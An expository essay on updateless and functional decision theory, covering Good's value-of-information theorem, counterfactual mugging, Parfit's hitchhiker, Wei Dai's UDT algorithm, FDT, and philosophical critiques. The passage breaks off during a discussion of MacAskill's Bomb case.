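# Updateless decision theory and the cost of updating on evidence

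## When can free evidence leave an agent worse off?

On most accounts of rationality, an agent revises its beliefs as it learns and then does whatever the revised beliefs favour. In some situations, chiefly those in which somebody else forecasts the agent's choice, such an agent can expect to end up with less than one that settles on a plan and keeps to it. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009 in response to this difficulty. An agent that follows UDT acts on the plan that looked best before the evidence came in, even where the evidence now favours something else. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) responds to the same difficulty with a closely related theory, functional decision theory (FDT).

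In the standard account of choice, an agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be and a utility to each possible outcome, which is a number for how much it wants that outcome. The *expected utility* of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it holds before it receives a piece of evidence. *Updating*, or conditioning, replaces the prior with the probabilities conditional on what the agent has observed. For example, someone who thinks rain is 50% likely, and 90% likely given a wet forecast, moves to 90% on hearing that forecast. A *policy* is a complete plan, with an action for every observation the agent might make, such as "umbrella if the forecast is wet, no umbrella if it is dry". Its *ex ante value* is its expected utility, calculated with the prior.

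Decision theorists disagree about how an act should bear on these probabilities. An agent that follows *causal decision theory* (CDT) picks the act with the best expected causal effects. An agent that follows *evidential decision theory* (EDT) picks the act with the highest expected utility given that it performs that act, so it also counts what the act would reveal about the world. The two theories recommend different acts in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a transparent box holds $1,000. A *predictor* forecasts the agent's choice beforehand and puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box; otherwise it leaves the box empty. The predictor is right 99% of the time. For an EDT agent, taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that the money is there, so that choice is worth $990,000 in expectation,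 against $11,000 for taking both. A CDT agent takes both boxes, because its choice can't change what is in the opaque box and taking both brings $1,000 more either way.

### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) recounts Ayer's example of a bet on a horse. The horse has one probability of winning given that a champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact plus many more. If each probability correctly reflects the evidence it is based on, it is hard to see why the better-informed one is a better guide. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good answered with a proof that acting on more evidence never lowers expected utility when the evidence is free. Hosiasson, a Polish logician, had published a close forerunner of this proof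 in 1931, Frank Ramsey had left a version in manuscript, and Leonard Savage had proved another in 1954.

Suppose an agent can choose among some acts now, or can first learn, at no cost, which of several answers to a question is true. Write P(e) for the prior probability of answer e, and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of act a once the agent has updated on e. Good's theorem is then

Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ maxₐ EU(a).

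The left side is the value of looking first, and the right side is the value of the best single act without looking. The inequality holds because the act that is best without looking is still available after every answer. Given each answer, the agent's choice does at least as well as that act, so the average over answers is at least as high. Looking is strictly better if some answer with positive probability would make that act no longer the best one.

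Suppose an agent can accept or decline a bet on a fair coin that wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. If the agent must choose before seeing the coin, accepting and declining both have an expected value of 0. If it sees the coin first, it accepts if the coin landed heads and declines if it landed tails, which gives an expected value of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

Learning something true can sometimes leave an agent worse off. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, imagines someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 in any weather. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so this person would stay in. If they learn only that it is sunny or windy, the average for going out rises to 10, so they go out. If it is in fact windy, they get 6 instead of the 8 they would have got by staying in. Good's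 theorem allows this kind of bad luck, since it rules out only that an agent should *expect* to lose by looking at the evidence.

Much of the theorem's appeal comes from the thought that an agent can always ignore a fact. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) examines when this holds for an agent that has a set of priors and judges each option by its lowest expected value across the set. Free information can have negative value if the agent has to act on the signal, but not if it may adopt a constant policy, which prescribes the same act whatever the signal. The result concerns a different decision rule from Good's, but the point about constant policies still applies. An agent that always updates and then does what looks best cannot see how a coin landed and act as if it hadn't.

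### The assumption that fails

Good's proof handles the answers one at a time. Write π for a policy and π(e) for the act it assigns to answer e. In Good's setting the ex ante value of a policy is

V(π) = Σₑ P(e) · u(π(e), e),

where u is the payoff. The act for tails appears in the tails term and nowhere else, so the agent can fill in its policy line by line, and the best act on each line gives the best total. This works only if the payoff after one answer does not depend on what the agent would do after another, or on a forecast of its choice. Let someone predict what the agent would do on tails, and pay it on heads according to the prediction. Now the act for tails appears in the heads term too. The act that does best on the tails line may cost more on the heads line than it saves.

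Decision theorists usually call this *act-state independence*, the assumption that an agent's act makes no difference to the probabilities of the states that determine its payoff. Pettigrew explains that this assumption is built into Savage's theory. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists it among the theorem's requirements and notes that the guarantee fails in strategic settings, where other parties respond to what the agent does. Observing something must also not change it. Skyrms illustrates this in *The Value of Knowledge* with a film in which Costello, who must keep a match dry, says he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago.

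Good's theorem amounts to the advice "look before you leap", at least when looking is free. Ahmed and Salow (2017), in *Don't Look Now*, propose different advice: "make your act depend on the answer to a question". Suppose someone about to bet on heads or tails can tie the bet to tomorrow's weather. The bettor then has four options instead of two: heads regardless, tails regardless, heads if it rains and tails if it doesn't, and the reverse. The four include the original two, so the best of the four cannot be worse than the best of the two. The bettor need never find out whether it rained, since a computer could place the bet according to the weather. Looking first is good advice only when it is a way of getting the best of the four options.

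Free evidence can leave an agent worse off even without a predictor. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. A glance narrows the position only to within one step on either side. For 60 cents the agent can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the position is odd, or one that pays $1 if it is even. Before looking, it would sensibly buy neither. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so the agent buys the "even" ticket and loses. If the hand is at an even position, the agent buys the "odd" ticket and also loses, so a glance is certain to cost it 60 cents. Good's proof requires a set of possible findings of which exactly one is true, and here the findings overlap. Philosophers dispute whether perception works this way.

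With a predictor, free evidence can leave an agent worse off even when the observation is exact. The items on Ahmed and Salow's larger menu are policies, and adding policies still never lowers the value of the best one. But it does not follow that the agent should look and then choose, because choosing the best act after each answer no longer gives the best policy.

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, finds the weak point on the left side of the inequality, in the expression for the value of looking. It weights each answer by the probability the agent gives it now, before deciding whether to look. He calls this "a hand-wavy shortcut" and tests it on a Newcomb problem in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor has taken this offer into account. Suppose an EDT agent is confident that it will decline to look and will take only the opaque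 box, so it is nearly certain that the box is full. Taking both boxes when the opaque box is full yields $1,001,000, so the formula gives looking a value close to that. But an EDT agent that looks takes both boxes whatever it sees, and the predictor will have foreseen this and probably left the box empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, looking is worth $11,000 and declining to look is worth $990,000. The EDT agent therefore declines to look even though looking is free, as Skyrms had also argued it would.

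Schwarz reconstructs the proof and makes two conditions explicit. First, each answer must be equally probable whether the agent looks or chooses any of the acts without looking. Second, given an answer, each act must offer the same prospects whether or not the agent has learned that answer. The peek violates the first condition. Learning who did it before reading a crime novel violates the second, because it makes the novel less fun to read.

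### Counterfactual mugging and Parfit's hitchhiker

Vladimir Nesov posed *counterfactual mugging* in 2009 on the discussion site LessWrong. In it, Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has come up tails, and Omega has truthfully explained all this and is asking for the $100.

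Handing over $100 now brings the agent nothing. A CDT agent refuses, and so does an EDT agent, as LessWrong's *Counterfactual mugging* page notes. By the prior, though, the two policies compare as follows:

- Pay if asked: ½ × (−100) + ½ × 10,000 = 4,950
- Refuse if asked: ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0

The agent has a choice to make only on tails, where keeping the money is better than losing $100. If it picks the best action for each answer separately, it therefore refuses to pay. Refusing saves $50 in the tails term of the sum but gives up $5,000 in the heads term.

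*Parfit's hitchhiker*, after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure with more at stake. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to the city if the agent will agree to pay her $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival. She cannot enforce the deal once they get there, but she can tell whether the agent means it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version she detects lies with 99% accuracy, and being left to die is equivalent to losing $1,000,000. Assume that she is equally accurate about honest promises. Then:

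- Pay on arrival: 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990
- Refuse on arrival: 0.99 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × 0 = −990,000

Once in the city, the agent is safe whether or not it pays, and paying only makes it $1,000 poorer, so CDT and EDT agents both refuse. An agent that can predict its own refusal cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver will almost always leave it in the desert. The agent's policy therefore affects how likely it is to see the city. An agent that would pay sees it 99 times in 100, and one that would refuse sees it 1 time in 100. In the mugging, the policy affects what the agent receives on heads, but the coin stays fair.

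The expected payoffs before the coin toss determine which policy an agent should want to have had. It is harder to say whether an agent that already knows how the coin fell has a reason to pay.

### Loss from learning and loss from choosing too late

CDT and EDT agents end up equally badly off in these cases, but for different reasons, as becomes clear when the evidence is hidden. Suppose Omega has made its forecast and the agent must answer before seeing the coin, with the $100 due only on tails. For an EDT agent, saying yes is conclusive evidence that Omega forecast a yes. It therefore agrees, since agreeing has an expected value of $4,950 and declining has an expected value of $0. If it sees tails first, it refuses, because nothing it does then would be evidence of a $10,000 payment. Judged beforehand, seeing the coin lowers this agent's expected payoff by $4,950, so it would pay any smaller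 sum to avoid seeing it.

The hitchhiker case gives the same result. Suppose the agent can sign a payment order that takes effect only in the city, at a time when it cannot tell whether it is in the car or still in the desert. An EDT agent signs, because signing is evidence that the driver predicted it would pay. Knowing that it has arrived leaves it 979,010 worse off. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about a Newcomb problem with two transparent boxes, where an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold. On their figures, the blindfold is worth $979,000 to the agent, the difference between $990,000 in an ordinary Newcomb problem and $11,000 when it can see into both boxes.

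A CDT agent refuses to pay even without the information. Omega has already made its forecast, so agreeing can only cost the agent $100 with probability one half. The driver has already made up her mind, so signing the order can only cost the agent its fare. The agent gets 0 from Omega whether or not it sees the coin, and −990,000 in the desert whether or not it learns where it is, so the information doesn't leave it worse off.

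Philosophers dispute how far this immunity extends. Skyrms argued that Good's theorem holds for CDT in general, provided that the evidence only tells the agent about the state of the world and doesn't change its payoffs. Pettigrew reports a stronger result that Michael Nielsen proved in 2024. Among a broad family of decision theories that includes EDT, the theorem holds only for certain forms of CDT. Schwarz nonetheless describes a case in which a CDT agent should avoid looking out of a window. A predictor has put $1 in a black box if she expected the agent to look, and $2 in a white box if she expected it not to. The agent thinks each forecast equally likely. If it doesn't look, it takes the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If it does look, it becomes confident that she expected this and takes the black box, which was worth 50 cents on average before it looked. Looking leaves the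 agent worse off because it learns that it looked, whatever it sees outside. This case is compatible with Nielsen's result, which covers an agent that learns only which one of a fixed set of answers is true, because Schwarz's agent also learns something about itself.

In the mugging and in the desert, a CDT agent lacks a *commitment*, a step that fixes a later action so that later learning cannot change it. The agent must take this step before the forecast. If it signs a binding contract to pay before Omega examines it, the contract causes Omega to forecast payment. A CDT agent counts that effect in full, so signing is worth 4,950. In the desert, a binding contract is worth 979,010 until the driver makes up her mind, and after that it only obliges the agent to pay. According to LessWrong, people generally accept that an agent that can commit in advance should do so, and argue only about what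 an agent should do if it never had the chance.

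## How does an updateless agent choose?

An updateless agent pays Omega without a contract. When it sees tails, it works out which response to tails is best according to its prior, and gives that response. Dai credits Nesov with the idea of solving counterfactual mugging without updating. A few months later, Dai developed the idea into a general decision method and published it on LessWrong as *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009).

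### Dai's algorithm

Dai describes the decision from the position of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to an input, X, which contains all its memories and everything it has sensed. It must return an output, Y, its decision. Dai treats the universe as a computer program that runs S at some point. The agent doesn't know which program its universe is, so it cares about a list of them, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Its utility function U assigns a number to each way the whole list could run.

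On receiving X, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. It takes one possible output Y and supposes that S returns Y on X.
2. It works out how each world-program would then run. Any program that runs S on X will receive Y, and so will any program that runs different code which always gives the same answers as S.
3. It can't trace every consequence with certainty, so it assigns a probability to each combination of histories E = ⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩, where E₁ is a full record of how P₁ runs. Dai leaves this job to an unspecified "mathematical intuition".
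4. It multiplies each probability by the utility of that combination and adds up the results.
5. It does the same for every other output, and returns the one with the highest total.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the total as

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E),

where M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as in E if S returned Y on X.

The prior is part of the utility function U. If what the agent wants in one world doesn't depend on what happens in another, U is a weighted sum of separate utilities for each world. The weights are the prior, and no observation changes them. The agent uses the input X only to identify which of its outputs it is now choosing.

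An updateless agent can still learn from experience. If a world never runs S on X and does not otherwise depend on what S returns for X, it adds the same amount to the total for every Y. The agent can therefore ignore that world when comparing outputs, without setting its probability to zero and scaling up the rest. In ordinary situations, the remaining worlds are exactly those in which the agent observes X, so the agent ranks outputs the same way it would after updating on X.

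Dai illustrates this with an urn that holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent sees which colours have come out so far and states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears, a rule under which honest probabilities do best on average. The agent chooses the rule for turning histories into predictions that scores best across all 3,628,800 orders in which the balls could come out. S receives the input "red, red" only in orders that begin with two red balls, so its output for that input affects the score only in those orders. Three of the eight balls left are then red, so the best output is 3/8. Updating on the first two draws gives the same answer.

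### Counterfactual mugging as a program

Dai also writes counterfactual mugging as a world-program. With heads and tails exchanged to match Nesov's version, it runs as follows:

- The agent starts with $100.
- On tails, the program runs S on the input "tails" and deducts $100 if S returns "pay".
- On heads, the program runs Omega's prediction of what S would return on "tails", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "pay".

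The agent has seen tails. The heads world never runs S on "tails", but it contains a prediction of what S would return there, so it does not drop out. If Omega predicts perfectly, the totals are:

- Return "pay": ½ × 0 + ½ × 10,100 = 5,050
- Return "refuse": ½ × 100 + ½ × 100 = 100

Paying is better by $4,950, the same margin as in Nesov's calculation. Omega doesn't have to predict perfectly for paying to be better. Paying costs $50 on average because of the tails world. Each percentage point it adds to the chance of a "pay" prediction is worth $50 on average because of the heads world, so paying is better if it raises that chance by more than one point.

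### Choosing a whole policy at once

Dai's 2009 algorithm, now known as UDT 1.0, considers its output on one input at a time. In 2010 Dai found a problem it fails to solve. Omega copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and tells each copy its number. Each then chooses A or B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10, and otherwise they get nothing.

Copy 1 has to work out what copy 2 would do if S returned A on the input "1". The copies run the same code on different inputs, so the answer isn't obvious. If A from one copy implied A from the other, B would imply B as well, and both options would be worth nothing. If A from one implied B from the other, both options would be worth $10, and copy 1 might as well return A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also returns A, so they get nothing.

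Dai's correction, UDT 1.1, puts X aside and compares complete policies. For a policy f, McAllister writes

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E).

The agent first finds the policy f* with the highest expected utility, and only then looks at its input X and returns f*(X). In the example there are four policies. Two give both copies the same letter and earn nothing. The other two, "A on 1 and B on 2" and the reverse, earn $10 for each copy. Both copies run the same calculation and break the tie the same way, so they choose the same policy and each carries out its part.

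A better tie-breaking rule would not have fixed UDT 1.0. Suppose "A on 1 and B on 2" paid each copy $20 and the reverse paid $10. The two good policies would no longer tie, but copy 1 still could not tell what choosing A implied about the other copy's choice.

In counterfactual mugging, the agent has a choice on only one input, so both versions pay. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), an explainer on LessWrong, reduces the theory to choosing the strategy with the greatest unconditional expected utility. To do this, an agent must be able to list the inputs it might receive. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation.

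### Functional decision theory

FDT begins from CDT and changes what the agent imagines altering. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7,336 when someone enters 6,288 + 1,048, though neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the two calculators' behaviour *subjunctively depends* on the function that both compute. An agent and an accurate prediction of it are related in the same way. Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe copies down what a calculator shows, her note also depends on the sum. Correlation alone is not enough, because if two calculators happen to be pink, painting one green would leave the other pink.

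Write P for the agent's probabilities, G for a graph of what depends on what, x for its observation and V for its utility. The operation do(…) sets one variable to a chosen value and recalculates only what lies downstream of it in the graph. The two theories then tell the agent to choose the act a that maximises:

- CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

When evaluating a choice, a CDT agent sets its physical act, while an FDT agent sets a variable in its model that stands for the output of its own decision function. Everything that subjunctively depends on that output then changes too. A CDT agent also conditions on its observation x, which removes every world in which it would have seen something else, whereas an FDT agent uses x to pick out which output to set. If it observed y instead, it would set FDT(P, G, y) and keep the same probabilities over worlds.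 In counterfactual mugging, it sets its output for tails, and the heads world, which contains Omega's prediction, keeps its probability of one half.

FDT agents do not treat every correlation as a form of control. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) describes a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter only if either the rumour is false and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving it, or the rumour is true and she will not pay. An EDT agent that receives the letter pays, because paying would be proof that there are no termites. An FDT agent refuses, because its output affects whether the letter arrives but not whether there are termites, so a policy of paying only adds a loss of $1,000 whenever the house is sound.

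An agent following the FDT equation as written chooses an output for one observation at a time, as a UDT 1.0 agent does. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version in which the agent chooses a policy, which makes a difference in some problems with several agents. Soares and Levinstein call FDT a generalisation of UDT, but the two theories represent a choice differently. Dai meant UDT to be evidential, so a UDT agent considers what is likely given that S returns Y, whereas an FDT agent intervenes on the output. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli say in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) that the lack of formal definitions makes the two hard to compare.

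### Two separable ideas

UDT joins two ideas, as Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, explain. One is to choose a policy by the prior, which David Gauthier had advocated in 1994. The other is to treat whatever computes or predicts the agent's algorithm as changing along with its output. An agent can adopt either idea without the other. In counterfactual mugging with a perfect predictor, paying is better than refusing by the following amounts:

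| | Prediction changes with the choice | Prediction stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent keeps its prior** | +$4,950 | −$50 |
| **Agent updates on tails** | −$100 | −$100 |

The agent pays only if it keeps its prior and treats the prediction as depending on its choice. If it keeps its prior but treats the prediction as settled, it expects the same amount on heads whatever it does, and paying only adds a 50% chance of losing $100. If it updates on tails, it assigns the heads world probability zero, so changing the prediction there adds nothing to its expected payoff.

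The dependence between choice and prediction may be causal. MacDermott and colleagues draw causal graphs with a separate node for the agent's policy. If a predictor bases its prediction on the policy, the policy causes the prediction, and an agent that chooses among policies by their causal effects takes this into account. They call this theory updateless CDT. They compare it with five others on Newcomb's problem, on the version with two transparent boxes, and on a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with identical source code. In that dilemma, each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

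| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Identical twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| FDT with updating | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

All three theories that update take both transparent boxes, and all three updateless ones take only one. Updateless CDT and FDT differ in the twin case. An updateless CDT agent defects because neither twin's policy causes the other's. An FDT agent cooperates because it treats the two policies as outputs of one function.

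The same difference appears when someone predicts an agent's behavior from an old copy of its code. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who has such a copy and a computer virus. The virus will cost the researcher and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million, and the researcher will release it only if confident of being paid. An updateless CDT agent pays, since nothing it chooses now can affect the copy. An agent that treats the copy's output as identical to its own refuses, and the researcher foresees this and never releases the virus.

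Keeping the prior can matter even when nobody reads the agent's mind. In a card game that *Embedded Agency* treats as equivalent to counterfactual mugging, Alice holds a high or a low card and doesn't want Bob to work out when it is high. Once she sees a low card, she has nothing to lose by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer a high card whenever she declines, so she must hide low cards too to keep the secret.

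### What information is worth to an updateless agent

An EDT agent would pay to avoid seeing Omega's coin, but an updateless agent has no reason to. Let V(π) be the ex ante value of a policy π, including the effects of any predictions about π. An agent that doesn't look must do the same thing whatever the answer is, so it can follow only a constant policy. An agent that looks can follow any policy, including the constant ones. The best value in the larger set can't be lower:

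max V(π) over all policies ≥ max V(π) over constant policies.

Because this argument compares whole policies, it does not assume act-state independence, as Good's proof does. It assumes instead that the agent can observe evidence and then act as if it had not. Soares and Fallenstein observe that an agent that selects policies can always act as if it were conditioning on its observations, but an agent that conditions cannot always act as a policy selector would.

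Information can also benefit an updateless agent when a predictor is involved. Suppose the agent can bet on Omega's coin, winning $10 on heads and losing $10 on tails, and Omega's offer doesn't depend on the bet. Without seeing the coin, the agent expects $0 from the bet and $4,950 from Omega. If it sees the coin first, it can take the bet only on heads and still pay Omega on tails, raising its expected total to $4,955.

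The inequality assumes that a constant policy is worth the same whether or not the agent looks. That assumption fails if somebody reacts to the agent's looking. In Schwarz's window case, even an updateless agent does better by not looking if the predictor is reliable, because the predictor puts out more money when she expects the agent not to look. Yudkowsky and Soares state that functional decision theorists never give information a negative expected value, but this holds only if nobody reacts to the agent's looking.

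### Supposing that a function returned something else

UDT and FDT agents have to ask what would happen if their decision function returned each of several outputs. A fixed function has only one output on a given input, so all but one of these suppositions are contradictory, like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible starting point a *counterpossible*. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the agent can't use logic alone to decide which consequences to count.

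The answer can therefore depend on how someone describes the world. If Omega's prediction runs S itself, then supposing that S returns "pay" changes the prediction. Suppose instead that Omega runs a separate program, identical to S line by line. Supposing that S returns "pay" could then mean that both programs return "pay", or that S no longer matches Omega's program, which still predicts refusal. Dai's algorithm takes the first view, but it includes no general method for deriving such consequences. Imperfect predictors add another difficulty, because their programs only resemble the agent's. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that FDT needs theories of counterpossibles and of similarity between algorithms, and that neither theory is complete.

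Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether the agent could ask what would happen if it ran a different function. That doesn't help, because the predictor is forecasting the function the agent actually runs. The agent would have to suppose that every forecast of its actual function matched the other function's behavior, which is the original problem again. They instead assume the agent already has a correct graph of subjunctive dependence, and say that how to discover one is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

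An agent could, in principle, learn about causal dependence by experiment. MacDermott and colleagues explain that it could find agents similar to itself, assign them acts at random, and record what happens. But nobody can randomly assign outputs to a mathematical function, and they conclude that nobody has yet explained how an FDT agent could learn what it needs to know.

If someone specifies how outcomes depend on the agent's policy, choosing a policy is ordinary optimisation. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), a learning agent plays Newcomb's problem by choosing a probability of taking one box, and a predictor of adjustable accuracy reads that policy. With the paper's payoffs, taking one box is best when the accuracy exceeds 55%. The agent consistently found the best policy on both sides of that threshold, but it used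 a world model built for Newcomb-like problems.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if a conjecture were false, even though this may be contradictory, and people can usually tell when someone is predicting them. The comparison with mathematicians is imperfect, because mathematicians do not yet know whether the conjecture is false, while an agent may be able to calculate its own output before it finishes deliberating.

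MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT could probably substitute for FDT. It needs only the observed correlations between policies and outcomes, and seems to differ from FDT only in problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined. But Soares and Fallenstein object to EDT's use of conditioning. If an agent is already certain what it will do, every alternative has probability zero, and the expected utility conditional on that alternative is undefined.

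## Why pay after learning that you have lost?

Omega's coin has landed tails, so the agent knows it will never receive the $10,000, and Omega is asking for $100. Suppose also that Omega will never return and that nobody else will learn what the agent did. Everyone agrees that a policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 before the toss, but they disagree about whether this gives the agent any reason to pay now.

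### The desert and the transparent boxes

Many people think that Parfit's hitchhiker should pay the driver. Far fewer would give up money in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher. Box A holds $1,000. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in box B only if she expects the agent to leave A behind when it sees that both boxes are full. The agent sees that both are full. The common view is that it should take both.

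Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two problems are equivalent. The driver gives something worth $1,000,000 to agents who, she predicts, will then part with $1,000, and so does the predictor. The payoffs bear this out, if the agent takes both boxes whenever B is empty:

| Outcome | Hitchhiker | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gets help and gives up $1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Agent gets help and keeps the $1,000 | 0 | 1,001,000 |
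| Agent gets no help | −1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Each figure on the right is 1,001,000 higher than the one beside it. Adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change the difference between policies, so with 99% accuracy, giving up the $1,000 is better by 979,010 in both problems.

Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people's intuitions differ because of the framing. The money in the box is vivid in one story and death in the desert is vivid in the other, and a hitchhiker who keeps the money also betrays someone who saved his life. But if people would pay the driver out of a sense of moral debt, their intuition is weak evidence that a purely self-interested agent should pay. A critic can accept that the two cases are equivalent and conclude that such an agent should keep the money in both.

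### The case for keeping to the policy

Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for leaving the $1,000 behind, one of which starts from precommitment. With advance notice, CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves to take only box B. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to act predictably as though one had. Binding takes foresight and often money, and an agent that acts this way without binding itself needs neither. A causal decision theorist can reply that signing a contract in time causes the predictor to fill the box, whereas leaving $1,000 behind when the box is already full causes only the loss of $1,000.

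According to the argument from the value of information, a rational agent should never pay for a blindfold, but an EDT agent would do so here. This counts against EDT, but it does not show that refusing to pay after learning that you have lost is a mistake, since a CDT agent also refuses and has no use for the blindfold.

The argument from utility is that FDT agents almost always find box B full, while CDT and EDT agents almost always find it empty. Yudkowsky and Soares think the other two arguments get their force from this fact. They say everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, so it would be strange if another theory were correct. Causal decision theorists traditionally answer that the predictor is rewarding irrationality, much as one could invent a predictor who enriches only agents that choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares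 reply that such a predictor rewards a method of choosing, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to the choice she expects, and any agent can choose one box.

In counterfactual mugging, the argument from utility depends on which agents one counts. Agents that pay do better on average across all tosses, but among agents that have seen tails, those that refuse are $100 better off than those that pay.

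Yudkowsky and Soares add that an agent using a correct theory should endorse using it. A CDT agent that could rewrite itself would stop using CDT for future predictions but keep using it for predictions already made. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that rationality can be inconsistent over time in this way.

In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) states the requirement more exactly. A decision rule is *self-recommending* if the plan its follower would carry out is among the plans the rule ranks highest. No rule can pass this test in every situation. For example, someone who knows that a coin landed heads, but will forget this before betting, should prefer a plan of always betting on heads to any rule that relies on her later beliefs. Meacham therefore applies the test only to agents who expect to update by conditioning, keep the same desires and follow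 the rule.

EDT still fails because, with transparent boxes, it ranks a policy of taking one box above the policy of an EDT agent. CDT fails even in a case without a predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve one by one over two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she accepts infinitely many, she must leave Eden, which she values at −10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting any one piece adds a little value and doesn't change whether she accepts infinitely many. She therefore accepts them all and ends with 1 − 10 = −9. If she had stopped after 100 pieces, she would have ended with almost 1.

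### When it pays to be irrational

A disposition can be good to have even if the acts it leads to are not rational. Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, argues this in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In one of his examples, Stormy is considering blackmailing Donald over an indiscretion. If he exposes her instead of paying, they both suffer, and he suffers more than if he had paid. She will blackmail him if she expects him to act in his own interest and pay, and leave him alone if she expects him to bring them both down. Donald would therefore be better off if she knew he was irrational.

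Suppose a blackmailer has made the threat anyway, a single payment of $1 would save the victim from ruin, and the victim's choice will never influence another blackmailer. An FDT agent still refuses, because blackmailers seldom threaten agents that refuse. Schwarz calls this recommendation insane, since "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

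Schwarz also questions whether FDT agents do better. In front of two full boxes, a CDT agent gets $1,001,000 and an FDT agent gets $1,000,000. FDT agents come out ahead only if one also counts how often each kind of agent gets to see a full box. Schwarz thinks this comparison makes sense for an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime. But which agent does better then depends on the environment. If somebody offers terrible choices to FDT agents and excellent ones to CDT agents, the engineer should build a CDT agent. The engineer can also change what the agent wants. A CDT agent proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to submission will refuse blackmail without a new decision theory. It would still take both transparent boxes, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

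In another of his cases, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that parenthood would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If the man also follows FDT, he considers what it recommends to everyone who follows it, including his father. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so he has children and is miserable. An engineer designing only the son would not choose FDT here, because changing the son's theory would not change the father's decision. A defender of FDT can say that having children is the better policy by a prior on which the man's existence is still uncertain, but that helps only if such a prior should guide someone who already knows that he exists.

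### Bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, by the philosopher William MacAskill (2019), describes a case in which keeping to the policy kills the agent. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she expected the agent to take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she wrote in a note that she had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

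An FDT agent takes Left. If burning to death is as bad as losing $10 billion, the two policies compare as follows:

| Policy on seeing the bomb | Value before the prediction | Value with the bomb in view |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | −$10⁻¹⁴ | −$10,000,000,000 |
| Take Right | −$100 | −$100 |

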